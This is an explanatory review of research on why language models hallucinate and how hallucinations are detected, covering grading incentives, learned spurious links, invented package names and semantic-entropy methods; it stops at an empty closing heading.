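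The number of facts that appear once in the training data is an estimate of how many facts are missing from it, so the facts that appear once are not necessarily the ones the model gets wrong. The model could memorise all of them and still do no better than the bound. Real facts are also less arbitrary than the theory assumes. For example, a biography that calls someone a Capricorn narrows down their birthday even if it never gives the date.

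Other errors have different causes. When asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten attempts. The correct answer is 1, and the model wasn't missing a fact. The difficulty probably came from tokens, since the model receives the word in chunks such as "EEP" instead of as letters. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, spelled the word out and counted correctly. False training text also causes errors, such as the quotation about insanity wrongly credited to Einstein. The proofs leave these errors out because they assume that the training text is true.

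### Whether hallucination is inevitable

Kalai and colleagues think hallucination is inevitable only for base models, which have had pretraining but no further training. They give the example of a system that would never hallucinate because it answers a fixed set of questions using a database and a calculator, and says "I don't know" to everything else.

Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, claim to prove the opposite. They list all possible models and all possible inputs, then define a "ground truth" that differs from the first model's output on the first input, from the second model's output on the second input, and so on, so every model is wrong on at least one input. They also use the halting problem, the question of whether a given program will ever stop running. No program can answer it correctly in every case, so a model that always says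 yes or no must make infinitely many mistakes.

The conflict comes mostly from how hallucination is defined. Mohsin and colleagues count any difference from the ground truth as a hallucination, so "I don't know" counts as one unless it is the specified answer. A model that abstains on hard halting questions is incomplete, but it hasn't stated anything false. Their list argument also uses a ground truth constructed to disagree with the models, so it is weak evidence about questions such as birthdays or capitals.

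Still, a system that answers only a fixed set of questions isn't much use. Kalai and colleagues cite theoretical work showing that, for broad classes of languages, a model that generalises beyond its training data must either produce some invalid outputs or fail to produce some valid ones. A useful model can therefore hallucinate less by answering fewer questions.

### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

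Training after pretraining could teach a model to abstain when it is unsure, but Kalai and colleagues argue that standard tests discourage abstaining. If a correct answer earns one point and anything else earns nothing, a guess with even a 1 per cent chance of being right has a higher expected score than "I don't know". Nine of the ten popular tests they examined mainly grade this way, and developers use such scores to choose between models and training methods.

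They propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above a threshold, $t$. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs $t/(1-t)$. If the model has a probability $p$ of being right, its expected score for answering is

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

This is positive exactly when $p$ is greater than $t$. At a threshold of 0.75, a wrong answer loses 3 points. (The 2025 preprint misprints this penalty as 2.) For a model that is 60 per cent confident, the expected score from answering is $0.6 - 0.4 \times 3 = -0.6$ points, so it should abstain.

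| Threshold | Cost of a wrong answer | Expected score at 60% confidence | Expected score at 80% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 | 0.2 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 | −1.0 |

Penalizing wrong answers is an old idea that some school examinations use. The newer part of the proposal is to state the penalty in the question, so that a model can adjust how readily it guesses. In the version they published in *Nature* in 2026, Kalai and colleagues call this an *open rubric* and test it on four models with 4,326 factual questions. They compared each model's ordinary answers with those it gave under a simple safeguard, in which the model answers twice and abstains if it judges the two answers inconsistent. The table shows GPT-5's average scores.

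| Scoring | Ordinary answers | With the safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Rule not stated, no penalty | 0.49 | 0.42 |
| Rule not stated, errors cost 1 | 0.05 | 0.28 |
| Rule stated, no penalty | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Rule stated, errors cost 1 | 0.18 | 0.30 |

The safeguard reduces errors, but ordinary accuracy scoring makes it look as if it worsens performance. When the scoring rule was stated, the safeguard helped all four models at every penalty. The comparison is slightly uneven, because when errors had no penalty the safeguard picked the better of two answers instead of abstaining. GPT-5 scored higher when it was told about the penalty, which suggests that it could adjust its guessing to some extent. But when each error lost 3 or 9 points, the ordinary answers of all four models scored below zero, so they would have done better by never answering.

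This is good evidence that accuracy scores can hide an improvement, but weaker evidence that they explain why hallucinations persist, since the experiment doesn't show developers rejecting a safeguard because of its score. OpenAI's summary of the work by Kalai and colleagues also says that evaluations do not directly cause hallucinations. Web search doesn't remove the incentive to guess, because right-or-wrong grading still rewards guessing whenever the search finds nothing useful.

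The proposal also simplifies what people want from an answer. Users rarely state a confidence threshold, and the right one depends on the stakes. Inventing what an acronym stands for usually does less harm than overstating how many people a lift can carry. Treating every reply as correct, wrong or an abstention leaves little room for partial knowledge. "Probably in autumn" would have been a better reply about Kalai's birthday than any of the three dates, and more useful than "I don't know", but the scoring rule has no obvious way to give credit for it.

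## How one learning process yields both sound inference and hallucination

Missing facts and right-or-wrong grading help explain why models guess, but models can also hallucinate because of something they have learned. A model that learns Raul lives in Paris may reasonably infer that he speaks French. But if the other Parisians in its training data all happen to program in Java, the model may infer that Raul does too.

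### What follows from living in Paris

After fine-tuning on new facts, a model can draw conclusions that no training example contained. Researchers call this *out-of-context reasoning* because the facts behind the conclusion are in the model's parameters, not in the prompt. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) traces the term to work by Berglund and colleagues in 2023 and describes two later results. Models trained on examples of insecure code could correctly state that the code they write is insecure. A model trained to give nineteenth-century names for birds began to act more generally as if it came from the nineteenth century, which the examples did not justify.

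In *Generalization or Hallucination?*, Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tested whether sound and unsound conclusions come from the same ability. They invented 100 people and sorted them into five groups of 20. Everyone in a group shared two properties, such as living in Paris and speaking French. The training data gave the first property for all 20 people but the second for only four. The researchers then checked whether the models extended the second property to the other 16.

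This test used five kinds of link. One matched cities with the languages people speak there, and another matched the same cities with the wrong languages, such as Paris with Mandarin. The other three linked profession to a disliked colour, sport to a taste in music, and country of birth to a programming language. For example, Daniel Gray was born in Brazil and codes in Assembly.

For each of the remaining people, a model assigned probabilities to ten candidate answers: the five facts and the five second properties. The *rank* of the linked answer is the number of candidates with a higher probability, so 0 is the top and 9 the bottom. The *mean rank* is the average over all those people. Random guessing would give a mean rank of 4.5. A model that had learned only what type of answer to give, such as a programming language, would average 2. The linked answer counts as correct in every column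 of the table, so a low mean rank in the last four columns means that the model had learned an unfounded link.

| Model | City and its language | City and wrong language | Birth country and programming language | Profession and disliked colour | Sport and music |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.00 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 1.64 | 0.56 |
| OLMo-7B | 0.07 | 1.33 | 0.15 | 1.84 | 0.17 |
| Qwen-2-7B | 0.13 | 4.55 | 3.63 | 0.82 | 0.40 |
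| Mistral-7B | 0.00 | 2.10 | 1.48 | 1.15 | 1.28 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.00 | 1.18 | 0.77 | 0.93 | 0.63 |

Of the 20 scores for unfounded links, 17 are below 2 and 10 are below 1. Every miss adds at least 1 to the total, so OLMo-7B's score of 0.15 means it put the linked programming language first at least 85 per cent of the time. All five models did best with the true languages, but they surely knew from pretraining that Parisians speak French, so they may not have needed the four examples.

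Huang and colleagues also tried six learning rates, which set how far each training step moves the parameters, and reported the best test score. The table therefore shows how easily models can learn such links, but ordinary fine-tuning may create them less often. A second experiment used 500 real names and randomly paired ten birthplaces with ten sports. Guessing among the sports would give a mean rank of 4.5, while the five models had mean ranks between 0.68 and 3.30.

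Whether these answers count as hallucinations is debatable. Every example in the training data fitted the link between birthplace and programming language, and someone who knew nothing else might reasonably expect the next person to fit it too. The conclusion is unsound because we know that being born in Brazil doesn't make anyone use Assembly. For the same reason, it fails Bartha's first condition for a good analogy, which is a clear connection between the known similarity and the inferred feature. The pretraining data presumably included plenty of text about Brazilian programmers, but a few contrary examples outweighed it.

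### Why training favours the link

Huang and colleagues explain the result with a model simple enough to analyse mathematically. It has a single layer, and what it learns amounts to a table of scores with a column for each person and a row for each possible answer. Suppose Alice and Raul both live in Paris, and the training data mentions Alice's French but not Raul's. A simplified version of the table looks like this:

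| | Alice | Raul |
|---|---|---|
| Lives in Paris | 1 | 1 |
| Speaks French | 1 | $x$ |

Any value of $x$ fits the training data. But gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts the parameters, tends towards the table that is smallest by a certain measure, which depends on how the model stores the table.

If the model stores each entry separately, the measure is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. Here that is $\sqrt{3 + x^2}$, which is smallest when $x$ is 0, so the model ends up with no view about Raul's French. Transformers, the type of model behind nearly all chatbots, instead produce the table by multiplying two matrices together. The measure is then the *nuclear norm*, which tends to be smaller when columns repeat the same pattern. For this table it is

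$$\sqrt{3 + x^2 + 2\,|1 - x|}$$

This equals about 2.24 when $x$ is 0 and reaches its minimum of 2 when $x$ is 1. Raul's column then becomes a copy of Alice's, and the model predicts that he speaks French. The numbers would be the same if the second row read "programs in Java", since the calculation does not take into account whether one thing causes the other.

Huang and colleagues trained both versions of the one-layer model. The two can represent exactly the same tables, and both learned the training data perfectly, but only the version with two matrices extended the link to new people. They also prove how strong the link must be. If training makes the right answer outscore every other answer by at least 1, then for people whose second property was missing from the training data, the linked answer wins by at least

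$$\min\left(\sqrt{\frac{m_{\text{train}}}{m_{\text{test}}}},\ 1\right)$$

where $m_{\text{train}}$ and $m_{\text{test}}$ are the numbers of people in a group with and without that property in the data. With 4 and 16 people, the lead is at least 0.5. With 1 and 19, it is still at least 0.23, which fits the finding that a few examples are enough.

The proof covers one layer with a simplified form of attention, the operation that lets a transformer combine information from different tokens, so it can only suggest what happens in a model with dozens of layers. Other researchers have reached similar conclusions by different routes. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Hallucinations Arise?*, treat prediction as a search through a network of connected items and find that paths the model uses often collapse into shortcuts. A model that has repeatedly gone from a city to its country and then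 to a language might start jumping straight from city to language. The shortcut usually gives the right answer, but it skips the step where an exception could have come up. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of In-Context Learning and Out-of-Context Hallucination*, argue that models also follow and ignore the evidence in a prompt by a common mechanism. (They use "out-of-context" to mean unfaithful to the prompt, which is a different sense.)

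Fine-tuning a model on new facts may also make it hallucinate more about things it already knew. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) cites work by Gekhman and colleagues, who found that this can happen once the model has learned the new facts, and that models learn unfamiliar facts more slowly than familiar ones.

### Rules and arbitrary facts

Xu and colleagues use their distinction between reusable rules and arbitrary facts to work out how much a model has to store. A rule such as "your father's mother is your grandmother" takes little space no matter how many families it covers, but each new birthday takes additional space. The simplest version of their theory has no rules, only a long list of plausible claims, a few of which are randomly chosen to be true. The model sees every true claim in training.

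The model gives each claim a score and accepts those above some threshold. Let $a$ be the *recall*, the share of true claims it accepts, and $\beta$ the *false-positive rate*, the share of false claims it accepts. Let $R$ be the most information, per true claim, that the scores can carry about which claims are true. Xu and colleagues prove that

$$\beta \ge \exp\left(-\frac{R + h(a)}{a}\right), \qquad h(a) = -a \ln a - (1-a)\ln(1-a)$$

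$R$ is in *nats*, a unit of information equal to about 1.44 bits. The function $h$ is the *binary entropy*, which is 0 when the model accepts every true claim and about 0.69 when it accepts half of them.

With 3 nats per fact and full recall, the bound is $e^{-3}$, or about 5 per cent. At half recall it is $e^{-(3 + 0.69)/0.5}$, or about 0.06 per cent.

| Recall | Lowest possible false-positive rate, $R = 3$ | Lowest possible false-positive rate, $R = 6$ |
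|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5.0% | 0.25% |
| 90% | 2.5% | 0.09% |
| 75% | 0.9% | 0.02% |
| 50% | 0.06% | 0.0002% |

Birthdays illustrate these percentages. Each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones, and 3 nats of information can cut a list of candidates to about a twentieth of its length. A model that accepted every right date would therefore also accept about 18 wrong dates per person. If it accepted only half of the right dates, it could accept as few as about one wrong date for every four or five people. Changing the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other, and reducing both requires more information.

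This adds to the theory of Kalai and colleagues, in which hallucination comes from facts missing from the training data. Here the model has seen every fact and still cannot tell them all from the alternatives. Xu and colleagues build on *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* (Guo and Li, 2026), which also treats the task as testing whether a claim belongs to a stored set. They describe hallucination as an "unwanted generalization" of confidence from true claims to false ones that look similar.

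The bound depends on the strong assumptions that false claims vastly outnumber true ones (strictly, it holds in the limit as the true share goes to zero) and that nothing about a claim hints at whether it is true. Real facts are often less arbitrary than the second assumption requires. The bound is also a floor, and it doesn't show how close real models come to it. Nobody has measured $R$ for a commercial model. A model that can look facts up also doesn't have to store them all.

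In the fuller version of the theory, the model has to learn rules as well. What it retains from training divides into the rules, the arbitrary facts, and a record of which examples it happened to see. All three share one budget, $C$. If the model must accept all $n$ arbitrary facts, then

$$\beta \ge \exp\left(-\frac{C - C_{\text{rule}} - C_{\text{gen}}}{n}\right)$$

where $C_{\text{rule}}$ and $C_{\text{gen}}$ are the least that the rules and the record of examples can take up. Suppose a model has 5,000 nats for 1,000 facts. If all of it goes on facts, the bound is $e^{-5}$, or 0.7 per cent. If rules take 2,000 nats, it rises to 5 per cent. Learning the rules may still be worth it, since a single rule about grandmothers saves storing every grandmother separately.

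Xu and colleagues tested this on transformers with 0.66 to 18.4 million parameters, using made-up entities and relations in place of families. When the number of rules rose from 16 to 6,400 with the number of training facts fixed, models of a given size generally accepted more false claims. Larger models were less affected, and the largest could learn the rules and still keep the facts distinct.

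Barron and White also trained their tiny models on 50 capital cities. The smallest model, the only one that had solved the withheld sums, learned 8.2 per cent of the capitals, while the others learned them all. When each model was trained on sums and capitals together, none could solve the withheld sums, and the smallest got fewer than 40 per cent of all the sums right. Barron and White conclude that memorising and generalising may conflict in models of any size.

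The amount of data may explain the disagreement. Barron and White's models had only 196 sums to learn, few enough for the larger models to memorize, so finding a rule would have gained them little. Xu and colleagues used thousands of facts derived from shared rules, where learning the rules saves much more space. If so, extra capacity leads to memorization only when the dataset is small enough to memorize. Both experiments used models far smaller than commercial ones.

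### Invented package names

Programmers install software packages of ready-made code by typing their names, and a public registry lists the names that exist. The names follow conventions that a model can learn, but whether somebody has published a package under a particular name is arbitrary.

Language models can learn where packages for the programming language Go are hosted without learning which packages exist. Many are on GitHub, and *Secure or Suspect?* (2025) found that when models wrote Go code, they correctly gave GitHub addresses for packages but invented more than half of those addresses.

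In *Mitigating Package Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Model Editing* (2026), a model asked for Python packages for working with weather-forecasting tools gave two real names, cffi and iris, and two that don't exist in Python, ecmwfr and pyeawr. However, ecmwfr is a real package for another language, R, so at least one of the "invented" names may be a real name that the model learned and applied to the wrong language.

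*When LLMs Invent Rust Crates* (Zheng, Guan and Liu, 2026) reports many errors like this in Rust, where packages are called crates. Across six models, including GPT-5 and Claude 4 Opus, 22 per cent of the crates mentioned did not exist. Nearly half of these were real parts of Rust that the models treated as separate crates. Zheng and colleagues suggest that the models were applying habits from Python, where parts of the language and separate packages look much alike in code. If that is right, these errors are failed transfers from one language to another. Of the other names that came up more than ten times, 38.9 per cent belonged to other languages or systems, such as "winuser" from Windows.

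Zheng and colleagues also report that 86 per cent of the remaining inventions were within five single-character edits of a real crate. Five edits can change most of a short name, so this is not strong evidence that models make up names by varying real ones. Half of the ten most common "inventions" also look odd. "trefcell" and "thashset", for instance, are ordinary Rust names with a stray *t* in front. The software that extracted the names probably added some of those letters, so the true error rate may be lower. A third of the names lacked a hyphen that the nearest real crate has, as in "tokentree" for "token-tree", which is more convincing evidence that models vary real names.

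Newer models still make these mistakes. In *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, Churilov (2026) collected nearly 200,000 answers from five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4-mini. Between 3.6 and 5.0 per cent of the packages they mentioned did not exist, and 104 of the invented names came from all five models. That much overlap is unlikely to be chance, and Churilov suggests that the models learned the same informal names from tutorials or applied the same naming conventions too broadly.

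Of 2,282 package names that did not exist when a model produced them, 25 had been registered when the registries were checked about six months later. The model's answer and how it was produced had not changed, but the package now existed. At least 23 other names had once belonged to malicious packages that the registries had since removed, so a model may have learned those names from real packages. Registration doesn't make a package safe, since one of the 25 newly registered names carried malware.

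### When a model learns its own inventions

Training can also cause a model to memorize its own guesses. In reinforcement learning, the reward often depends only on the final answer. Suppose a model's reasoning includes the statement that Mount Everest is in Arizona, but the model then corrects the error and gives the right final answer. The reward applies to the whole output, including the sentence about Arizona.

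In *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training*, Atmakuru and Goyal (2026) tested whether models memorize such sentences. They trained six open models on questions about general knowledge or about a set of stories, and picked out false statements from reasoning that led to correct answers. They turned each statement into a multiple-choice question with the false claim as one option, and asked it at several points during training. For comparison, they did the same with false statements from questions the models never trained on.

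After a model was rewarded for an answer containing a false claim, it picked that claim 4.83 percentage points more often on average, compared with a rise of only 0.17 points for the comparison claims. The preference for the false claims did not fade during a second round of training. When Atmakuru and Goyal offered "None of the above" as an option, the models chose it 7.23 points less often than before the reward.

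Models retained the claims they had withdrawn about as well as those they had not, with an average gap of under a tenth of a point. Training raises the probability of each sentence separately, so "Everest is in Arizona" becomes more likely even when the next sentence is "No, that's wrong." The effect was strongest for hard questions. Atmakuru and Goyal suggest this is because correct answers to those questions are rare and the training method gives rare successes more weight.

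The rise was about five points, so most of the false claims did not become the models' usual answer. Choosing a claim from a list is easier than producing it unprompted, although the models did become more likely to write these claims out in full. Another language model, GPT-4.1-mini, labelled the false statements and will have made some mistakes. Still, the comparison with questions the models were not trained on makes it hard to attribute the rise to anything but the reward.

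When the model does retain a false claim, the origin of its answer changes. It first guessed where Everest is, but later it recalls the answer from its training. The later answer is pattern recognition, even though the claim is still false.

### Whether the origin can ever settle the matter

If one learning process can produce both true and false conclusions, knowing that an answer came from that process is not enough to determine whether the answer is true. One clear example is enough to show that a process can produce both, so it matters little that Huang and colleagues used invented people and models with at most 9 billion parameters. Their results are much weaker evidence of how often false conclusions arise in practice. The links in their study had no exceptions, whereas ordinary text describes Brazilians who use many different programming languages, and such exceptions might stop a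 model from learning a false link. The package names are better evidence of frequency because they come from commercial models doing an ordinary job.

A more specific description of an output's origin than "a learned link" could help us judge whether the output is sound, but only when combined with what we already know. If we knew that a model had added two numbers by carrying correctly, we would know that the sum was right, because we already know that carrying works. The method would then both produce the answer and justify it. Similarly, if we knew that a model had gone from "lives in Paris" to "speaks French", we could judge that step to be good, but we would be relying on what we know about Paris.

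Even the reliable link between living in Paris and speaking French has exceptions. If Raul moved there last month, he may not speak any French. The model's information about him supports "Raul probably speaks French", but not the unqualified claim that he does.

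## Confidence and agreement between repeated answers

Users can't see how a chatbot arrived at "Raul speaks French", but they can look for signs that the model was unsure. Without examining its internal activity, they can check the probabilities of the tokens it wrote, the confidence it states when asked, and whether it gives the same answer when they repeat the question.

### Probabilities and self-checks

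The simplest measure of confidence multiplies the probabilities of all the tokens in an answer, which penalises long answers. If every token has a probability of 0.9, a five-token answer scores 0.59 and a twenty-token answer scores 0.12. Researchers often average the logarithms of the probabilities instead. That removes the effect of length, but the score can still be lower when the probability is split between several ways of phrasing the same answer.

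Asking for a confidence between 0 and 100 avoids this problem, but that number is itself generated text. A method called P(True) measures confidence as the probability the model assigns to the token "True" when asked whether its answer is true.

Kadotani, Nishida and Nishida (2025), in *Can LLMs Detect Their Own Hallucinations?*, had GPT-3.5 Turbo falsify true sentences by changing one keyword, such as a musician's country from Scotland to Ireland. They then asked the same model, yes or no, whether each sentence contained misinformation. It detected 21.9 per cent of the false sentences when it answered immediately and 58.2 per cent when it reasoned step by step first. With reasoning, it detected over 80 per cent of the errors about geography and companies but under 40 per cent of those about people and entertainment. It also did better on subjects whose Wikipedia pages get more views.

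The model is old, and it wrote these falsehoods on request rather than by accident. The pattern still makes sense, because a model can't detect that the musician isn't Irish unless it has learned where he is from. A self-check is therefore least useful for obscure facts, where models guess most.

### Measuring disagreement in meaning

Another approach is to ask the same question several times and see whether the answers agree. Comparing the exact words would not work, because "Paris" and "It's Paris" are the same answer. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, solved this by comparing meanings:

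1. Sample several answers to the question. Their main experiments used ten, at a temperature of 1.
2. Group the answers that mean the same thing. Two answers go together if each one implies the other, which a second language model judges.
3. Calculate how widely the answers are spread across the groups.

The result is the *semantic entropy* of the question $x$:

$$\text{SE}(x) = -\sum_i P(C_i \mid x)\,\ln P(C_i \mid x)$$

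Here $P(C_i \mid x)$ is the probability of the $i$-th group, calculated from the token probabilities of its answers. If those are unavailable, the share of answers in the group works about as well.

Suppose a model is asked ten times when a certain bridge opened. Five answers say 1932, three say 1934 and two say 1937, all in various wordings. Then

$$\text{SE} = -(0.5 \ln 0.5 + 0.3 \ln 0.3 + 0.2 \ln 0.2) \approx 1.03 \text{ nats}$$

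Ten answers with the same meaning would score 0, and ten with ten different meanings would score $\ln 10$, or about 2.30. The formula uses only the sizes of the groups, so the score would still be 1.03 if the bridge had opened in 1937.

The method can group answers incorrectly. A model asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service sometimes answered 1998 and sometimes 1 October 1998. The full date implies the year but not the reverse, so the method put the two answers in separate groups and wrongly flagged the answer.

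Long texts need an extra step, since two biographies of the same person may cover different things. Farquhar and colleagues split each biography into single claims, had a model write questions that each claim would answer, and measured the semantic entropy of new answers to those questions. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) skips the questions. It generates 25 new versions of the text and groups them by whether they support, contradict or do not settle the claim. This is simpler, but entropy measures only how the versions are spread across these three groups, so a claim that all 25 contradict scores zero, the same as a claim that all 25 support.

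### How well semantic entropy finds errors

Researchers usually grade these methods by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1.0. Across 30 combinations of models and tasks, Farquhar and colleagues measured an average AUROC of 0.790 for semantic entropy, 0.698 for P(True) and 0.691 for entropy calculated without grouping answers by meaning.

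Later results depend heavily on the subject of the questions. In *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026), semantic entropy scored 0.88 on trivia questions with the small model Llama 3.2 3B but only 0.69 on medical questions. The plain probability of the answer did equally well on the medical questions. With Qwen3 4B, semantic entropy scored 0.84 on trivia and 0.65 on medicine. A score of 0.65 means that when a right answer is compared with a wrong one, the wrong one looks more trustworthy about a third of the time.

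These AUROC figures count any warning about a correct answer as a mistake, which is slightly unfair to the method. Farquhar and colleagues describe a model that, when asked about the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, sometimes named the right mutation and sometimes a neighbouring one. A user who asked once might have received the right answer, but it would have been a lucky guess, so high entropy is a reasonable warning.

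Most of the successors try to use less computation or to group answers less crudely. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) describes semantic entropy probes, which are designed to reduce computation by reading the signal from the model's internal activity. Kernel methods, including the one in *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models*, use degrees of similarity instead of all-or-nothing groups, which could help with cases like the two BSkyB dates. All these methods still measure how much the model's answers vary.

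### Errors that repeat

DeepSeek-V3 gave three different birthdays for Adam Tauman Kalai, which have a semantic entropy of $\ln 3$, or about 1.10, the highest possible for three answers. But a model that has learned to wrongly credit Einstein with the quotation about insanity will probably name him every time, which gives an entropy of zero. Farquhar and colleagues say their method isn't suited to consistent errors learned from training data.

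In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) sampled 15 answers to each question a model had got wrong. They called an error *self-consistent* if all 15 meant the same as the original wrong answer. The table gives the range of AUROC scores across four models and two question sets.

| Method | Errors that vary | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
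| P(True) | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |

The result in the last row was almost guaranteed, because Tan and colleagues selected errors on which every sample agreed, and the method looks for disagreement. The other two rows are more informative because those methods don't use repeated samples, yet both performed much worse. The model's own assessment of these answers is therefore only modestly helpful.

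Larger models made fewer errors that varied between repeated answers, but the number of self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly. If that continues, repeated sampling will miss a growing share of the remaining errors.

Asking a different model may help catch errors that one model repeats. Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6 per cent of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors. But models trained on similar text can share mistakes. Churilov found 104 invented package names that all five models produced, and these would have passed a check based on agreement between models.

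### Certain and wrong despite knowing the answer

A model can also give a wrong answer with high certainty even when it can give the right one. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) took trivia questions that a model reliably answered correctly, placed them after a short passage, such as a child's request for help with a school project, and kept the cases where the model now answered wrongly. Between 10 and 40 per cent of these errors were above the certainty threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones. This happened whether they measured certainty by token probability, the gap between the two likeliest tokens or semantic entropy. Many correct answers fell below the threshold.

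Any threshold will misclassify some errors, so those percentages could be noise. To check, the researchers compared the high-certainty errors from two different passages. For Llama-3.1-8B, the two sets of errors (measured by token probability on one set of questions) overlapped by 27 per cent, compared with under 4 per cent for randomly chosen errors. Something about the questions seems to produce these confident mistakes.

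One of the passages is a questionable test, though. It introduces Bob, a weaker student who only needs to pass an exam and is better off guessing than leaving a blank. The model has to continue with Bob's answer, so a wrong answer might be a good imitation of Bob. The child's request doesn't have this problem.

*HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025), a later paper by some of the same researchers, sorts hallucinations by whether the model can produce the right answer and by how certain it is of the wrong one. Among hallucinations where the model could produce the right answer, the paper reports that 9 to 43 per cent were highly certain. Some methods for reducing hallucinations worked well on average but did disproportionately badly on this group. We therefore can't use high certainty to determine whether a false answer reflects a false belief in the training text or a failure to use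 something the model had learned.

### When reasoning makes wrong answers agree

Many systems sample several answers and return the most common one. This works if the wrong answers vary enough that none of them gets many votes. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested whether wrong answers vary less when a model writes out its reasoning first. The Qwen3 models suit this test because users can turn reasoning on or off without changing the parameters.

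If a model gives $n$ wrong answers to a problem, and $n_a$ of them are the particular answer $a$, then the probability that two wrong answers picked at random are the same is

$$C = \sum_a \frac{n_a(n_a - 1)}{n(n-1)}$$

Althoubi asked every question eight times and measured the share of pairs of wrong answers to the same question that matched. For six wrong answers, this share is 0.2 if three different answers appear twice each, and 0.4 if one answer appears four times and two others appear once each. On a set of 500 mathematics problems, turning reasoning on raised the average from 0.30 to 0.49 for the 32-billion-parameter model. The average rose in all ten comparisons (two model sizes on five tests), and it rose nearly as much when Althoubi counted only problems that the model got wrong at least twice in both modes.

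Reasoning also made the models more accurate. The share of problems on which fewer than half the answers were right fell from 37 to 14 per cent. Users of a reasoning model will therefore see fewer errors, but asking again is more likely to repeat the errors they do see.

Althoubi weighted the votes by confidence in 280 combinations of method, model and test, and none was significantly better than a simple majority vote. With the 8-billion-parameter model, a high probability for the final answer was associated with correct answers when reasoning was off and with wrong answers when it was on. A developer who set a confidence threshold in one mode and used it in the other could discard the better answers.

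Agreement can mislead with larger models too. Althoubi cites a study by Ding in which GPT-4.1 was wrong 48 per cent of the time on difficult science questions even when more than 80 per cent of its answers agreed. The figure is approximate because Ding's data came from students' separate runs, and the exact version of the model was not recorded.

### What the signals do with an analogy

The table shows what we might expect if we asked a model each question ten times. These are predictions from the cases discussed so far, not measurements.

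| Question | Likely answers | What agreement alone would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| What is the capital of Australia? | Canberra every time | Reliable, correctly |
| When is a little-known person's birthday? | Several dates | Unreliable, correctly |
| Who said the line about insanity? | Einstein nearly every time | Reliable, wrongly |
| If cars behave like water in a pipe, how fast do they go when two lanes become one? | Twice as fast nearly every time | Reliable, wrongly |
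| What else behaves like a traffic jam? | Several good comparisons | Unreliable, wrongly |

The last two rows show why agreement is a poor test of analogies. A model that applies the pipe equation correctly will give the same wrong speed every time. When an open question has many good answers, a model may give a different one each time, and its answers will then have high semantic entropy. A new comparison may also have a low token probability only because few people have written anything like it.

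In the workshop paper *Can LLMs Recognize Their Own Analogical Hallucinations?*, Chen, Feng and colleagues (2025) studied a narrower kind of analogy, in which a model is told to write and solve examples related to a problem before solving the problem itself. They tested GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 on 200 school mathematics problems and 200 programming problems, and tried six measures of uncertainty that need only the model's text. People then graded the answers.

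Two of the six measures were somewhat useful. Kernel language entropy, which measures spread in meaning, did about equally well on mathematics and code. Lexical similarity, which measures overlap in wording, did better on mathematics, where correct solutions look much alike, and worse on code, where two good programs may share few words. The other four measures scored close to zero or below.

The next table gives the scores for kernel language entropy. A higher score means that the uncertainty estimates better separated good answers from bad ones, and a score of 1 means a perfect ranking.

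| Model and task | Examples the model wrote | Full answer using the examples | Answer without examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, mathematics | 0.354 | 0.187 | 0.103 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, programming | 0.289 | 0.200 | 0.098 |
| GPT-4, mathematics | 0.389 | 0.201 | 0.115 |
| GPT-4, programming | 0.317 | 0.215 | 0.121 |

Chen and colleagues conclude that analogies make models less uncertain and that most of the remaining uncertainty arises when the model transfers the solution to the new problem, but the scores don't support this directly. They measure how well uncertainty predicts errors, not how much uncertainty there is, so a model could have very low uncertainty at every step and still get a low score. The fall from the first column to the second suggests that uncertainty is a worse guide to errors in the final solution than to errors in the examples. If so, mistakes in the transfer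 are harder to spot than a bad choice of example.

Even that is tentative. The paper defines its score as a ratio of two areas, which can't be negative, but reports several negative values, so the calculation must have differed from the description. The examples were also problems of the same general type as the target, so this is near transfer at most, and the results may not apply to analogies between distant subjects.

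### Whether models abstain when they should

A model might be unsure of an answer and state it anyway, so researchers also test what models do when they lack the information. Şenol and colleagues gave 14 models their 3,000 questions of this kind, some of which were about details missing from a supplied document. The researchers scored abstentions and false claims. They also asked the models, in a separate message, to rate their confidence from 0 to 100, and checked whether the ratings matched the results.

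The combined scores ranged from 0.31 to 0.81 on a scale where 1 is best. Nearly all the models found the answer when a document contained it, so the low scores don't come from an inability to read. Models that abstained more often were not reliably better at stating their confidence, though 14 models are too few to settle whether the two are related.

A model that declined every question would get full marks for abstention on this test, so a high score doesn't show that a model can tell what it knows from what it doesn't. Şenol and colleagues also excluded replies where the model had used separate reasoning, and many people now use models with reasoning turned on.

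### Asking again on another day

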